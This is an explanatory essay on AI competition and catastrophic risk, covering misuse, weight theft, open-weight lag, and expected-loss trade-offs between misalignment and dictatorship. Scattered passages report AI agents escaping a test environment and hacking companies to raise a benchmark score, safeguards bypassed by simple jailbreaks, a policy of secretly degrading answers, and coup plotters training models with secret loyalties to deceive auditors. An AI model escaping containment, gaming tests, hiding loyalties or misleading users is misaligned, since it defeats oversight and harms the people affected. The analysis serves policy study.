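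### When rivalry protects and when it backfires

The forum post on Amodei and Baker suggests that rivals can stop a leader if they can notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out faster than the leader gains power. Its author observes that would-be conquerors such as Napoleon often succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and failed once their expansion slowed. Even the United States and the Soviet Union joined forces against Nazi Germany. The author thinks that a transition to superintelligence lasting ten years is much less likely to produce a dominant power than one lasting less than four.

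By this test, rivalry protects against concentrated power when the gap stays small or grows slowly enough for others to respond. In the earlier example, Birch, Cedar and several governments would have about three months to form an alliance against Ash. A reader of the post added that copies of one company's AI might cooperate with one another better than AIs from different companies do, which would further weaken the alliance. The protection also requires independent supplies of chips, and courts and legislatures that can still restrain their own government.

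Competition has little effect on the concentration of power if power would stay spread out anyway, for example because AI progress is gradual and cheap to copy. It also has little effect if the danger comes from automation itself, since workers can lose their bargaining power to many companies as easily as to one.

Rivalry becomes harmful when it turns into a race that sets off an intelligence explosion before anyone is ready to check the winner, or when a country merges its developers out of fear of a foreign rival and stops scrutinizing them. Both harms come from racing. Under a common rule, Ash, Birch and Cedar would reach automated research more slowly and with smaller gaps between them. A slower rivalry between states can still do harm if it lasts for decades, since the leaders Gibler studied gained their powers under lasting threats, whether or not war came.

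## What happens to misuse as more actors hold advanced AI?

People who can use AI nearly as good as the leader's are harder to dominate, but a few of them may want to use it to cause mass harm. Each additional holder of advanced AI might misuse it, so spreading the technology may keep raising misuse risk after it has stopped adding much protection against a monopoly.

Someone who wants to cause harm can look for a developer with weak safeguards, steal a model's weights, or download published weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission.

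### The least careful developer

A developer that runs its models on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban customers, repair safeguards that fail, and withdraw a model. Developers differ in how much of this they do. Suppose three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models, but only Ash and Birch block requests for help with weapons. An attacker will use Cedar, and Ash can't prevent that by making its own safeguards stricter. As more developers reach the same level of capability, it becomes more likely that at least one of them won't block such requests. A sole developer could be careless too, but a government would have only one set of safeguards to inspect.

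Safeguards already differ a great deal between developers. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on tasks in offensive hacking and in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested the model's successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, but never bypassed those on Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and chose the tests, but SaferAI's result also suggests that Zhipu's safeguards are weak.

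### Stolen weights

Each developer of a strong model is also a target for theft. A state that steals a model will probably keep it secret, so the theft would narrow another country's lead without arming terrorists. A criminal group might sell or leak the weights, and then anybody could use them.

Merging Western AI projects into one could make them easier or harder to guard. Forethought says a merged project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably help from government security experts. But it would also be a more valuable target, which would attract stronger attackers, and they might come earlier, before the project had finished building its defences. It could also be so large that it offered more ways in. If Ash, Birch and Cedar employ 2,000 people each and the government merges them into a project that grows to 10,000, there are 4,000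 more people for a spy to bribe or deceive.

Suppose each of the three companies has a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. If the chances are independent, there is a 27% chance that at least one company's weights are stolen. Merging the companies into one project would therefore make theft less likely overall if the project's annual risk were 20%, but more likely if it were 30%. Nobody knows how much harder attackers would try to steal from a merged project.

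Forethought does not reach a conclusion about the net effect. It expects a merger to do more to stop less capable thieves from stealing model weights than to stop China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger.

If one developer secures its model against theft but another publishes an equally good model a few months later, the security only delays misuse, because nobody then needs to steal the first model.

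### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists benefits and risks of publishing a model's weights. Users can run the model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that the developer will change or withdraw it, and some safety research requires access to the weights. But publication is irreversible, and people who have the weights can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

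The best closed models, which developers let people use without releasing the weights, are still ahead of the best open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

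Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in cybersecurity than they do overall. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI estimated the overall lag at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. AISI put the cybersecurity lag of earlier open-weight models at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

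These figures depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones, possibly because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on the public questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

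### Using the lag to prepare

A lag is useful because defenders can have a new capability before most attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That August, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

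Those four months helped only the people who could act within them. Suppose Ash gives defenders a new model in January and an open-weight model matches it in July. A browser company that updates its product every week has plenty of time to fix the flaws the model reveals. A hospital that needs nine months to replace old equipment is exposed for three months, even if it starts on the first day.

Developers can lengthen the period by giving defenders access before they sell the model to everyone else. Publishing each advance immediately would remove the incentive to race in Gan's model, but it would also make this early access impossible.

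Defenders' head start also gives careful developers a reason to hurry. Defenders got Mythos Preview first because a company willing to restrict it had built it first. If Zhipu had been ahead and had published the weights at once, attackers and defenders would have gotten the model at the same time. A developer that fears what a less careful rival might release can persuade itself that staying ahead is safety work, and a rival that thinks the same about it will race too.

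### When defenders have the same tools

Competition for customers spreads advanced AI to hospitals, banks and software companies, but also to criminals. Whether this raises or lowers the risk of misuse depends on how much the tools help criminals compared with the organizations defending against them.

If ten groups each attempted a catastrophic attack with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 65%. If wider access raises the number of groups to fifty, defenders have to cut each group's chance to about 2% to keep the overall chance at 65%. This is realistic for some kinds of attack, because one repair can stop all fifty groups. For others, defenders would have to protect every possible victim separately.

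Software is the more hopeful case, though defenders have to be quick. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) examines the period between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it, when attackers can learn about a flaw that still exists on people's computers. Working alone, the AI model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between mid-September and late October 2026, for about $1,000 of computing power each. It failed against Google's Chrome, on which the researchers spent about $100,000.

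The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a flaw nobody had made public. The researchers reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in the next release. That release protects everyone who installs it against the flaw, however many attackers there are. Ament and colleagues recommend delivering fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready to install. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

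Giving defenders the same model as attackers is much less reassuring for engineered pathogens than for software. Software can be updated overnight. A laboratory with excellent AI might design a vaccine quickly, but factories still have to make it and people have to take it, while the disease spreads on its own. SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused no biology tasks is worrying for this reason, particularly since the model was only a few months behind leading closed models on such tasks. The finding doesn't show that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help, because answering questions is easier than succeeding in a laboratory.

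The best way to stop a biological attack may be to control the physical steps an attacker would have to take, rather than the AI model. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* recommends such controls and argues that they probably work about as well whether or not models are open. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what they are making and for whom. These controls don't require anyone to decide who may use AI, so they add little to the power of AI companies. But they have the same weakness as model safeguards, since an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't check.

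### Who should have access to the strongest models?

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner describes, and disagrees with, the argument some people make for keeping the strongest models in few hands. According to this argument, AI that is good enough at programming and scientific research could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or create new biological weapons. Some terrorists would do these things, so making such AI widely available would eventually lead to disaster. The argument is strongest for pathogens, because one successful attack could kill millions and the damage could not be repaired within days. It is also stronger because publishing a model is irreversible, while a developer that wrongly withholds one can release it later.

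Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, would rather make the most of "adaptation buffers", the periods between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, than try to stop the capability from spreading. She calls this approach more realistic and less authoritarian. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already pointed out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. They proposed adaptation as a complement to such control.

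The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are also wary of strict controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues against such controls by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting their spread has taken an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas a finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy. The comparison is a weaker argument against controls on training new models, because training takes large numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies make.

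Other critics worry that restricting access to AI harms the people excluded. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that export controls and limited releases could consolidate power in a few companies and American agencies, and divert money from repairing vulnerable systems. Konwinski cites an Anthropic policy as an example of how a company might use such power. The policy could silently worsen the model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed it after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Konwinski also thinks secrecy is bad for safety, because outside researchers find mistakes that insiders miss.

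Restricting access to advanced AI may already have failed as a safeguard in cybersecurity. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that freely available models are now so close to the frontier that it no longer matters who can use the closed ones. This overstates the case a little, because CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. A few months of restricted access also gave defenders time to find thousands of flaws.

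There is little sign so far of the harm that supporters of restriction fear. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who says that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The evidence is weak either way, because attackers rarely announce which model they used and a month is a short time to plan a major attack.

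The two sides disagree more about permanent control than about a delay of several months. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* opposes the strictest controls on access but supports giving defenders access first. Even a short delay gives somebody the power to decide who counts as a defender. If Ash alone chooses, it can leave out Birch's customers or a newspaper that has criticised Ash. An independent body could choose instead, and could set an end date for the restriction in advance. But if a model would help someone make a pathogen, ending the restriction may be unsafe on any date before the physical controls work.

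## How can effects of opposite sign be weighed?

Adding AI developers may make misaligned AI and terrorism more likely while making dictatorship less likely. Judging whether that is a good trade requires estimates of how likely each catastrophe is with few developers and with many, and of how bad each would be. People seldom state those estimates when they argue about competition, and two people whose estimates differ can agree about every effect described so far and still want opposite policies.

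### Expected loss

Let m be the chance of a misalignment catastrophe, in which AI takes control from people. Let u be the chance of a misuse catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, if no misalignment catastrophe happens. Let c be the chance of extreme concentration of power if neither of the others happens. Lm, Lu and Lc are the losses each would cause. The expected loss is then

m·Lm + (1 − m)·u·Lu + (1 − m)(1 − u)·c·Lc.

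The formula multiplies each loss by the overall chance that it occurs. The factor (1 − m) appears twice because a terrorist or a dictator can act only if AI has not already taken over the world. This is a simplification, since a pandemic could also help a dictator take power.

Here c covers only concentration that is extreme in Stead and Hobbs's sense, or "dictatorship" for short, whether one person or a small group rules.

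The numbers below are invented.

| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| m | 10% | 15% |
| u | 2% | 5% |
| c | 30% | 15% |
| Overall chance of a misalignment catastrophe | 10% | 15% |
| Overall chance of a misuse catastrophe | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| Overall chance of dictatorship | 26.5% | 12.1% |
| Chance of any of the three | 38.3% | 31.4% |

Suppose Lm is 1, so losses are measured relative to misaligned takeover, and Lu is 0.5, because humanity might recover from a pandemic. The expected loss is then 0.109 + 0.265Lc with one project and 0.171 + 0.121Lc with several. These are equal when Lc is about 0.43, and several projects are better if Lc is higher. An Lc of 0.43 means that a guaranteed dictatorship is considered as bad as a 43% chance of misaligned takeover.

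Having several AI projects rather than one lowers the overall chance of catastrophe, because it reduces the risk of dictatorship more than it raises the risk of misaligned takeover. But one project is still the better choice for someone who thinks a dictatorship would be only a fifth as bad as a misaligned takeover.

Leaving out misuse lowers the threshold from 0.43 to about 0.35, so misuse matters only moderately here, and misalignment matters much more. If m with several projects were 30% instead of 15%, the threshold would be about 1.2 even without misuse, and several projects would be better only if dictatorship were worse than misaligned takeover. A gap of that size is plausible, since a third racing lab adds 22 percentage points in Gan's baseline.

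The gap between the two values of m matters more than their general level, but the level matters too. If m is 50% for one project and 55% for several, the gap is still five points, but the threshold without misuse rises from 0.35 to 0.61. Someone who is pessimistic about alignment has less reason to worry about dictators, because they expect that probably no human will end up in charge.

### How bad would a dictatorship be?

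Much depends on how long concentrated power would last. Past regimes have fallen to foreign armies, lost their leaders to old age, or faced changes in technology or society that favoured new values. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) lists these as sources of instability and examines how long AGI could keep an institution stable. AI soldiers and officials would not age, and they could keep following a ruler's instructions after the ruler's death. A regime that governed the whole world would also have no foreign enemies.

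*Stable totalitarianism*, a profile of the problem for people choosing a career, is more sceptical and ranks the problem somewhat below the highest priorities because the path to such a regime "involves multiple unlikely steps". That is a reason to expect most AI-enabled dictatorships to be temporary, but it has little bearing on how bad a permanent one would be.

How much a temporary dictatorship matters depends on how much weight one gives to future generations. Suppose a dictatorship would halve the value of life while it lasted and had a 20% chance of being permanent. Someone who cares equally about all future generations might put Lc at about 0.1, because even a century of tyranny is short compared with the future that could follow. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would see little difference between an eighty-year dictatorship and a permanent one, and might put Lc nearer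 0.5. In the invented example, the first person should prefer one project and the second several, even though they agree on all the facts.

How harmful concentrated power would be also depends on who holds it. Seth Herd, in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI*, gives a 90% to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome if one person gains lasting control of obedient superintelligence. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm. He argues that past rulers did most of their damage because they wanted wealth, feared being overthrown, or believed false reports. In one Soviet case, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev three times as much meat, then slaughtered so many animals that production suffered for years. A ruler with superintelligence would have unlimited wealth, no rivals and an honest adviser, and Herd expects such a ruler to become kinder over decades or centuries.

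Herd debated this with a writer who goes by cousin_it in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few*. cousin_it replied that rulers have usually treated people worse the more power they had over them. King Leopold II of Belgium was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese, so his character can't explain the difference. cousin_it added that a ruler with superintelligence might have no use for other people at all, and would probably choose an AI that agreed with everything the ruler said. Herd answered that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligence could get without hurting anyone.

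A reader of the debate also objected that comfort tends to make people complacent. Herd's ruler improves by asking the AI hard questions, but a person who can have any pleasure immediately may never ask them.

There is little evidence on either side. Nobody has ever held power as secure as Herd describes, so history can't test the central claim. Herd also uses late Russian serfdom as an example, but admits to knowing about it only from asking AI models. cousin_it cites real rulers, but all of them faced rivals or wanted something from the people they mistreated.

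Even Herd's forecast is compatible with a high Lc. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome, for instance under a sadist, at 1% to 10%. A regime that deliberately caused vast suffering could be worse than human extinction. If it were five times as bad as misaligned takeover, a 10% chance of it would raise Lc to 0.5 even if every other dictatorship were harmless, while a 1% chance would add only 0.05.

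Lc may also differ between the two columns of the table. cousin_it expects that if several AI-equipped rulers compete, those who spend least on ordinary people will win, and Herd also thinks rivalry would make rulers worse. If they are right, Lc should be higher with several projects, because concentration might then mean a few competing rulers instead of one secure one. Herd concludes that AI powerful enough to take over the world should be in as few hands as possible, while cousin_it would spread it widely. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI yet.

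### Human rule or misaligned AI?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson leans towards an Lc above 1. Davidson begins by comparing an ordinary person with an ordinary AI. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life often still does when nobody is watching. Developers reward AI for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor it far more closely than society monitors people. Davidson therefore expects future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would.

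However, people and AI systems that seize power are not typical. If an AI takes over, its training must have failed in some way, which makes bad values more likely. Davidson thinks a takeover would mainly be a sign that developers failed to make the AI accept human control. The AI could still want things that people would recognise as good.

A person who takes over the world is likely to be worse than the average person. Davidson expects someone self-obsessed, with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness). Such a person might be vengeful or sadistic, and AI seems less likely to be either. AI would also make fewer disastrous mistakes, but so would a human ruler who took its advice.

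Davidson mentions an important weakness in this argument. Developers may increasingly train AI on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing software. This training rewards productivity more than kindness, and an AI with those priorities might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to anyone.

The essay drew many objections on the forum LessWrong, where it appeared as *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One reader thought the argument was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard, and expected that training that rewards results would make alignment harder. Another pointed out that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well during training regardless of its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward. Its behaviour in training would then be little evidence of what it would do once nobody could stop it.

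Readers also argued about extinction. One critic of Davidson thought AI was much more likely than a person to cause it, since hardly any competent person wants everyone dead, and most of what people want besides food and shelter, such as being loved or feared, involves other people. A defender of Davidson replied that conquerors have always needed followers, so nobody knows what a ruler who needed none would do. Such a ruler might prefer AI companions and get rid of humans. The critic answered that extinction is still worse than a terrible regime, because the regime may eventually improve as long as some people survive.

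The good behavior of current models does count as evidence, since developers could have ended up with much worse. But that evidence comes from closely supervised systems, and an AI that had seized the world would be unsupervised. Our knowledge of powerful people is also limited, because all of them have faced others who could resist. The view that Lc is above 1 is therefore defensible but a poor basis for policy. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but still ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first.

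The formula's m and Lc should not be chosen independently, because both depend on how hard alignment is. If alignment is hard, AI takeover is more likely and would be worse, and both favour having fewer projects. If alignment is easy, takeover is unlikely, and an AI that did take over might keep many human values, which favours several projects.

One of Davidson's readers suggested that people deciding whether to work on alignment should compare a world where alignment only just failed with one where it only just succeeded, because their work matters most when the outcome could go either way. In a near failure, the AI is more likely to have kept some human values, so misaligned takeover would be less bad than in the average case.

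### How one risk changes another

An AI that ignores its owner is of little use to that owner in a coup. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI could disempower humanity, while AGI that reliably does what its owners want could let them dominate everyone else. They count a seizure of power by people as misuse, so their argument applies to both u and c.

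They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise this second danger. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. A designer can use the same method to overwrite a harmless model's training and give it harmful aims. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues more generally that different threats lead to trade-offs between ideals of alignment.

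Suppose that better alignment cuts m for a single project from 10% to 5%, but raises c from 30% to 40% because the owners can rely on their AI. Leaving out misuse, the expected loss rises for anyone who sets Lc above about 0.45. Even if c stayed at 30%, the overall chance of dictatorship would rise from 27% to 28.5%, because misaligned AI would less often take over first.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off may be avoidable. An AI aligned with the interests of everyone its actions affect would refuse to help a dictator, provided that nobody could retrain it. The result could also be worse than a trade-off, because the same AI could pose both risks. It might be obedient enough to carry out one devastating order and still disobey later.

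Rivals matter more as alignment improves, because the main remaining danger is then the people who give AI its orders. Rivals need obedient AI of their own to resist those people.

Plotting a coup could also make misaligned takeover more likely. Forethought's study of coups describes leaders who give AI secret loyalties. These leaders would have to teach a model to deceive auditors, then put it in charge of weapons with little supervision. The same arrangements would help a misaligned AI take over. If it did so during the coup, the loss would fall under m in the formula, even though a human's plot had caused it.

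A dictator might instead make misaligned takeover less likely by ending the race. If dictatorship were only a tenth as bad as misaligned takeover and reliably prevented it, a dictator would reduce the expected loss whenever the chance of misaligned takeover was otherwise above 10%. This is a reason to doubt very low values of Lc, the loss from dictatorship, or at least to notice what they imply. The argument also assumes that the dictator could stop developers in other countries and keep control of the AI during the coup. Someone who seized power in one country during a close international race would probably keep racing.

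Fear of dictatorship gives developers a reason to race, because they tend to trust themselves more than their rivals. If each developer believes that a rival would abuse AGI, each can conclude that it has a duty to build it first, even if it is unselfish and accepts that racing is dangerous.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when two teams know nothing about anyone's capability and the maximum capability is 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%. Credible limits on what the winner could do to the losers would lower enmity, so safeguards against dictatorship might also make developers more careful about misalignment.

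### A risk factor that also protects

Public health researchers ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, even though smoking is not itself a disease. The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to threats to humanity's future. The forum entry *Existential risk factor*, which draws on Ord's book *The Precipice*, defines such a factor as one that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, while a security factor decreases it. An existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's potential, through extinction or otherwise.

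Ord puts the existential risk over this century at about one in six, and thinks that as much as a tenth of it might vanish if war between great powers were impossible. That would lower the total by more than one percentage point, which would make great-power war a larger problem than many of the threats that lists of risks name individually.

In the invented example, competition can be either a security factor or a risk factor, if all three catastrophes are permanent. With m at 15%, having several projects lowers the total risk from 38% to 31%, so competition is a security factor. With m at 30%, the total rises to 43%, so competition is a risk factor. In both cases, c is 15%, half of what it is with a single project. Competition can therefore be a risk factor overall and still protect strongly against one danger, and removing it would remove that protection. A measure that made the rivals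 more careful could do better than a merger, because it would keep the protection.

Adding up the risks like this also assumes that every catastrophe is about equally bad, so it sets Lm, Lu and Lc to the same value. *Total existential risk* defends a similar assumption in most cases. Permanent collapse may be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are far worse than a future in which humanity fulfils its potential. The entry makes an exception for "hellish" catastrophes, which create enormous suffering as well as destroying humanity's potential. A cruel permanent dictatorship could be one of these. A dictatorship that collapses after thirty years falls short of an existential catastrophe, so a total of existential risk would leave it out.

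### What a leader does with a lead

A longer lead tends to lower m and raise c, because the leader has more time either to make its AI safe or to make itself impossible to challenge. It can't use the same months for both. If Ash uses its whole lead to pause for safety work, it gives up the advantage it would need to dominate. If it keeps improving its models instead, it keeps that advantage but gets no extra safety from the lead. A lead is therefore more reassuring when someone can make the leader pause than when the leader merely promises to. Even a pause leaves some of both risks, because Ash could still use its existing models to build weapons or win over officials, and Birch might be careless when it catches up.

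The best lead could be of intermediate length. Suppose that m is 20% with no lead, 12% with a six-month lead and 10% with an eighteen-month lead, while c is 5%, 10% and 35% for the same leads. If Lc is 0.5, the expected losses without misuse are 0.22, 0.16 and 0.26. In this example, the first six months improve safety a lot, and the next twelve mostly increase the leader's power. Nobody knows whether real leads work like this, but the pattern is plausible because the most urgent safety work comes first and a rival that is only a few months behind can still resist.

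### When even the signs are uncertain

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and for some policies nobody can be sure whether m or c would rise or fall. Using single numbers would therefore give false precision. It is better to give each estimate a range and check whether the preferred policy changes within those ranges.

If Lc is 0.5 in the original example, the expected loss is 0.241 with one project and 0.232 with several, a difference much too small to show which is better. The table shows how the advantage of several projects changes when one estimate varies across an invented range and the others stay fixed. A negative number means a single project is better.

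| Estimate | Range | Advantage at the low end | Advantage at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| m with several projects | 10% to 30% | +0.055 | −0.126 |
| u with several projects | 2% to 10% | +0.020 | −0.009 |
| c with several projects | 5% to 30% | +0.050 | −0.051 |
| Lc | 0.1 to 1 | −0.048 | +0.081 |

Every range here includes values that favour each side, so anyone who accepts these ranges should not be confident about how many projects to have. More knowledge would help most on misalignment, which has the largest effect on the answer, followed by the badness of dictatorship. Narrowing the estimate for misuse would teach us something useful about terrorism but would probably not settle the question.

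Changing one number at a time can mislead when the numbers depend on a common cause, such as the difficulty of alignment, so it is better to describe two complete worlds. Suppose that m is 2% with one project and 3% with several if alignment is easy, but 40% and 60% if it is hard. If c stays at 30% and 15%, Lc stays at 0.5, and misuse is left out, having several projects lowers the expected loss by 0.064 in the easy world and raises it by 0.14 in the hard one. Several projects therefore have the lower expected loss overall if the chance that alignment is hard is below about 31%.

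The answer now depends on that one estimate. Two people who disagree about it can stop arguing about competition and discuss how hard alignment is, which they can at least study with experiments. They might also find that they agree about alignment but disagree about Lc. In that case experiments on models won't help much, and they should discuss dictatorship instead.

A merger acts on several paths at once, since it changes racing, security and the number of people who could stop a coup. These changes have large, opposing effects that nobody can measure well, so even the sign of the total is doubtful. A measure is good whatever the values of Lm and Lc if it acts on only one path and lowers one risk without raising another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call such measures "uniform improvements". Their examples include independent risk assessments before a developer deploys AI, and clear legal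 liability for the harm it causes.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that racing between AI developers raises every kind of risk, so reducing it would lower them all. This is consistent with the idea that rivals check one another, as long as the measure slows the rivals without removing any of them. By contrast, they expect that publishing a powerful model's weights would, in some realistic situations, raise the risk of misuse by giving more people access to the model, but lower the risk of power concentrating in a few hands.

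Suppose a measure of this kind lowers m from 15% to 10% when there are several projects and changes nothing else. The threshold for Lc then falls from 0.43 to 0.10. Herd might still prefer one project, but most people could choose without first settling whether human rule is worse than AI rule. The same reasoning can support a single project. If safeguards lowered c for one project from 30% to 15% and changed nothing else, several projects would be better only if dictatorship were more than five times as bad as misaligned takeover.

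The choice between one AI project and several depends on whether it is easier to make a monopoly accountable or to make rivals careful. Davidson and Hadshar favour several projects partly because they have seen no convincing plan for making a monopoly accountable. Someone who had such a plan, or who thought that nothing could restrain competing developers, could reasonably favour a single project.

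Identifying a measure that acts on only one path takes some care. A rule that requires more safety work may also make labs speed up, as in Gan's model. An inspector with the power to block dangerous models could also block the models of a government's critics. A useful test is whether a developer, a rival state or an ambitious president would respond to the measure in a way that raises another risk. If any of them would, the measure acts on more than one path.

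A large improvement with a small side effect can be better than a tiny improvement with none. The case for a measure that acts on one path is strongest when people disagree about how bad the losses would be, since they can support it for different reasons. It also helps to choose measures that are easy to undo. Separate projects can merge later if misalignment proves to be the greater danger, but the people running a single project with enormous power might not let anyone split it up.

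## Can developers slow down together without forming a cartel?

A slowdown that binds every developer could lower misalignment risk and leave all the rivals in place. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said they wanted one. By early December they had agreed on audits but not on how fast to develop AI, and the US government suspected them of trying to protect their own position.

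### From an open letter to an outline for a law

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

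A week after OpenAI's announcement, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made the letter easier to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

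In January, Dario Amodei called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but on 12 September he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together fanatically on something nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

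Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have dangerous behavior to study. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay proposes three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of ongoing access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step straight away, whatever its rivals did. Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

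*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed with the essay within hours. Their agreement did not commit any of them to slowing down.

Their companies made a more formal commitment on 29 September, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI). Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, the Accord calls for four layers of control:

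- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board hears from all these people and makes sure the company acts.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

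Basu adds that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organisations' computers. If so, reports to an independent board committee might help, but a board that fears falling behind competitors has the same reason to ignore a warning as the executives do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this rule. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development.

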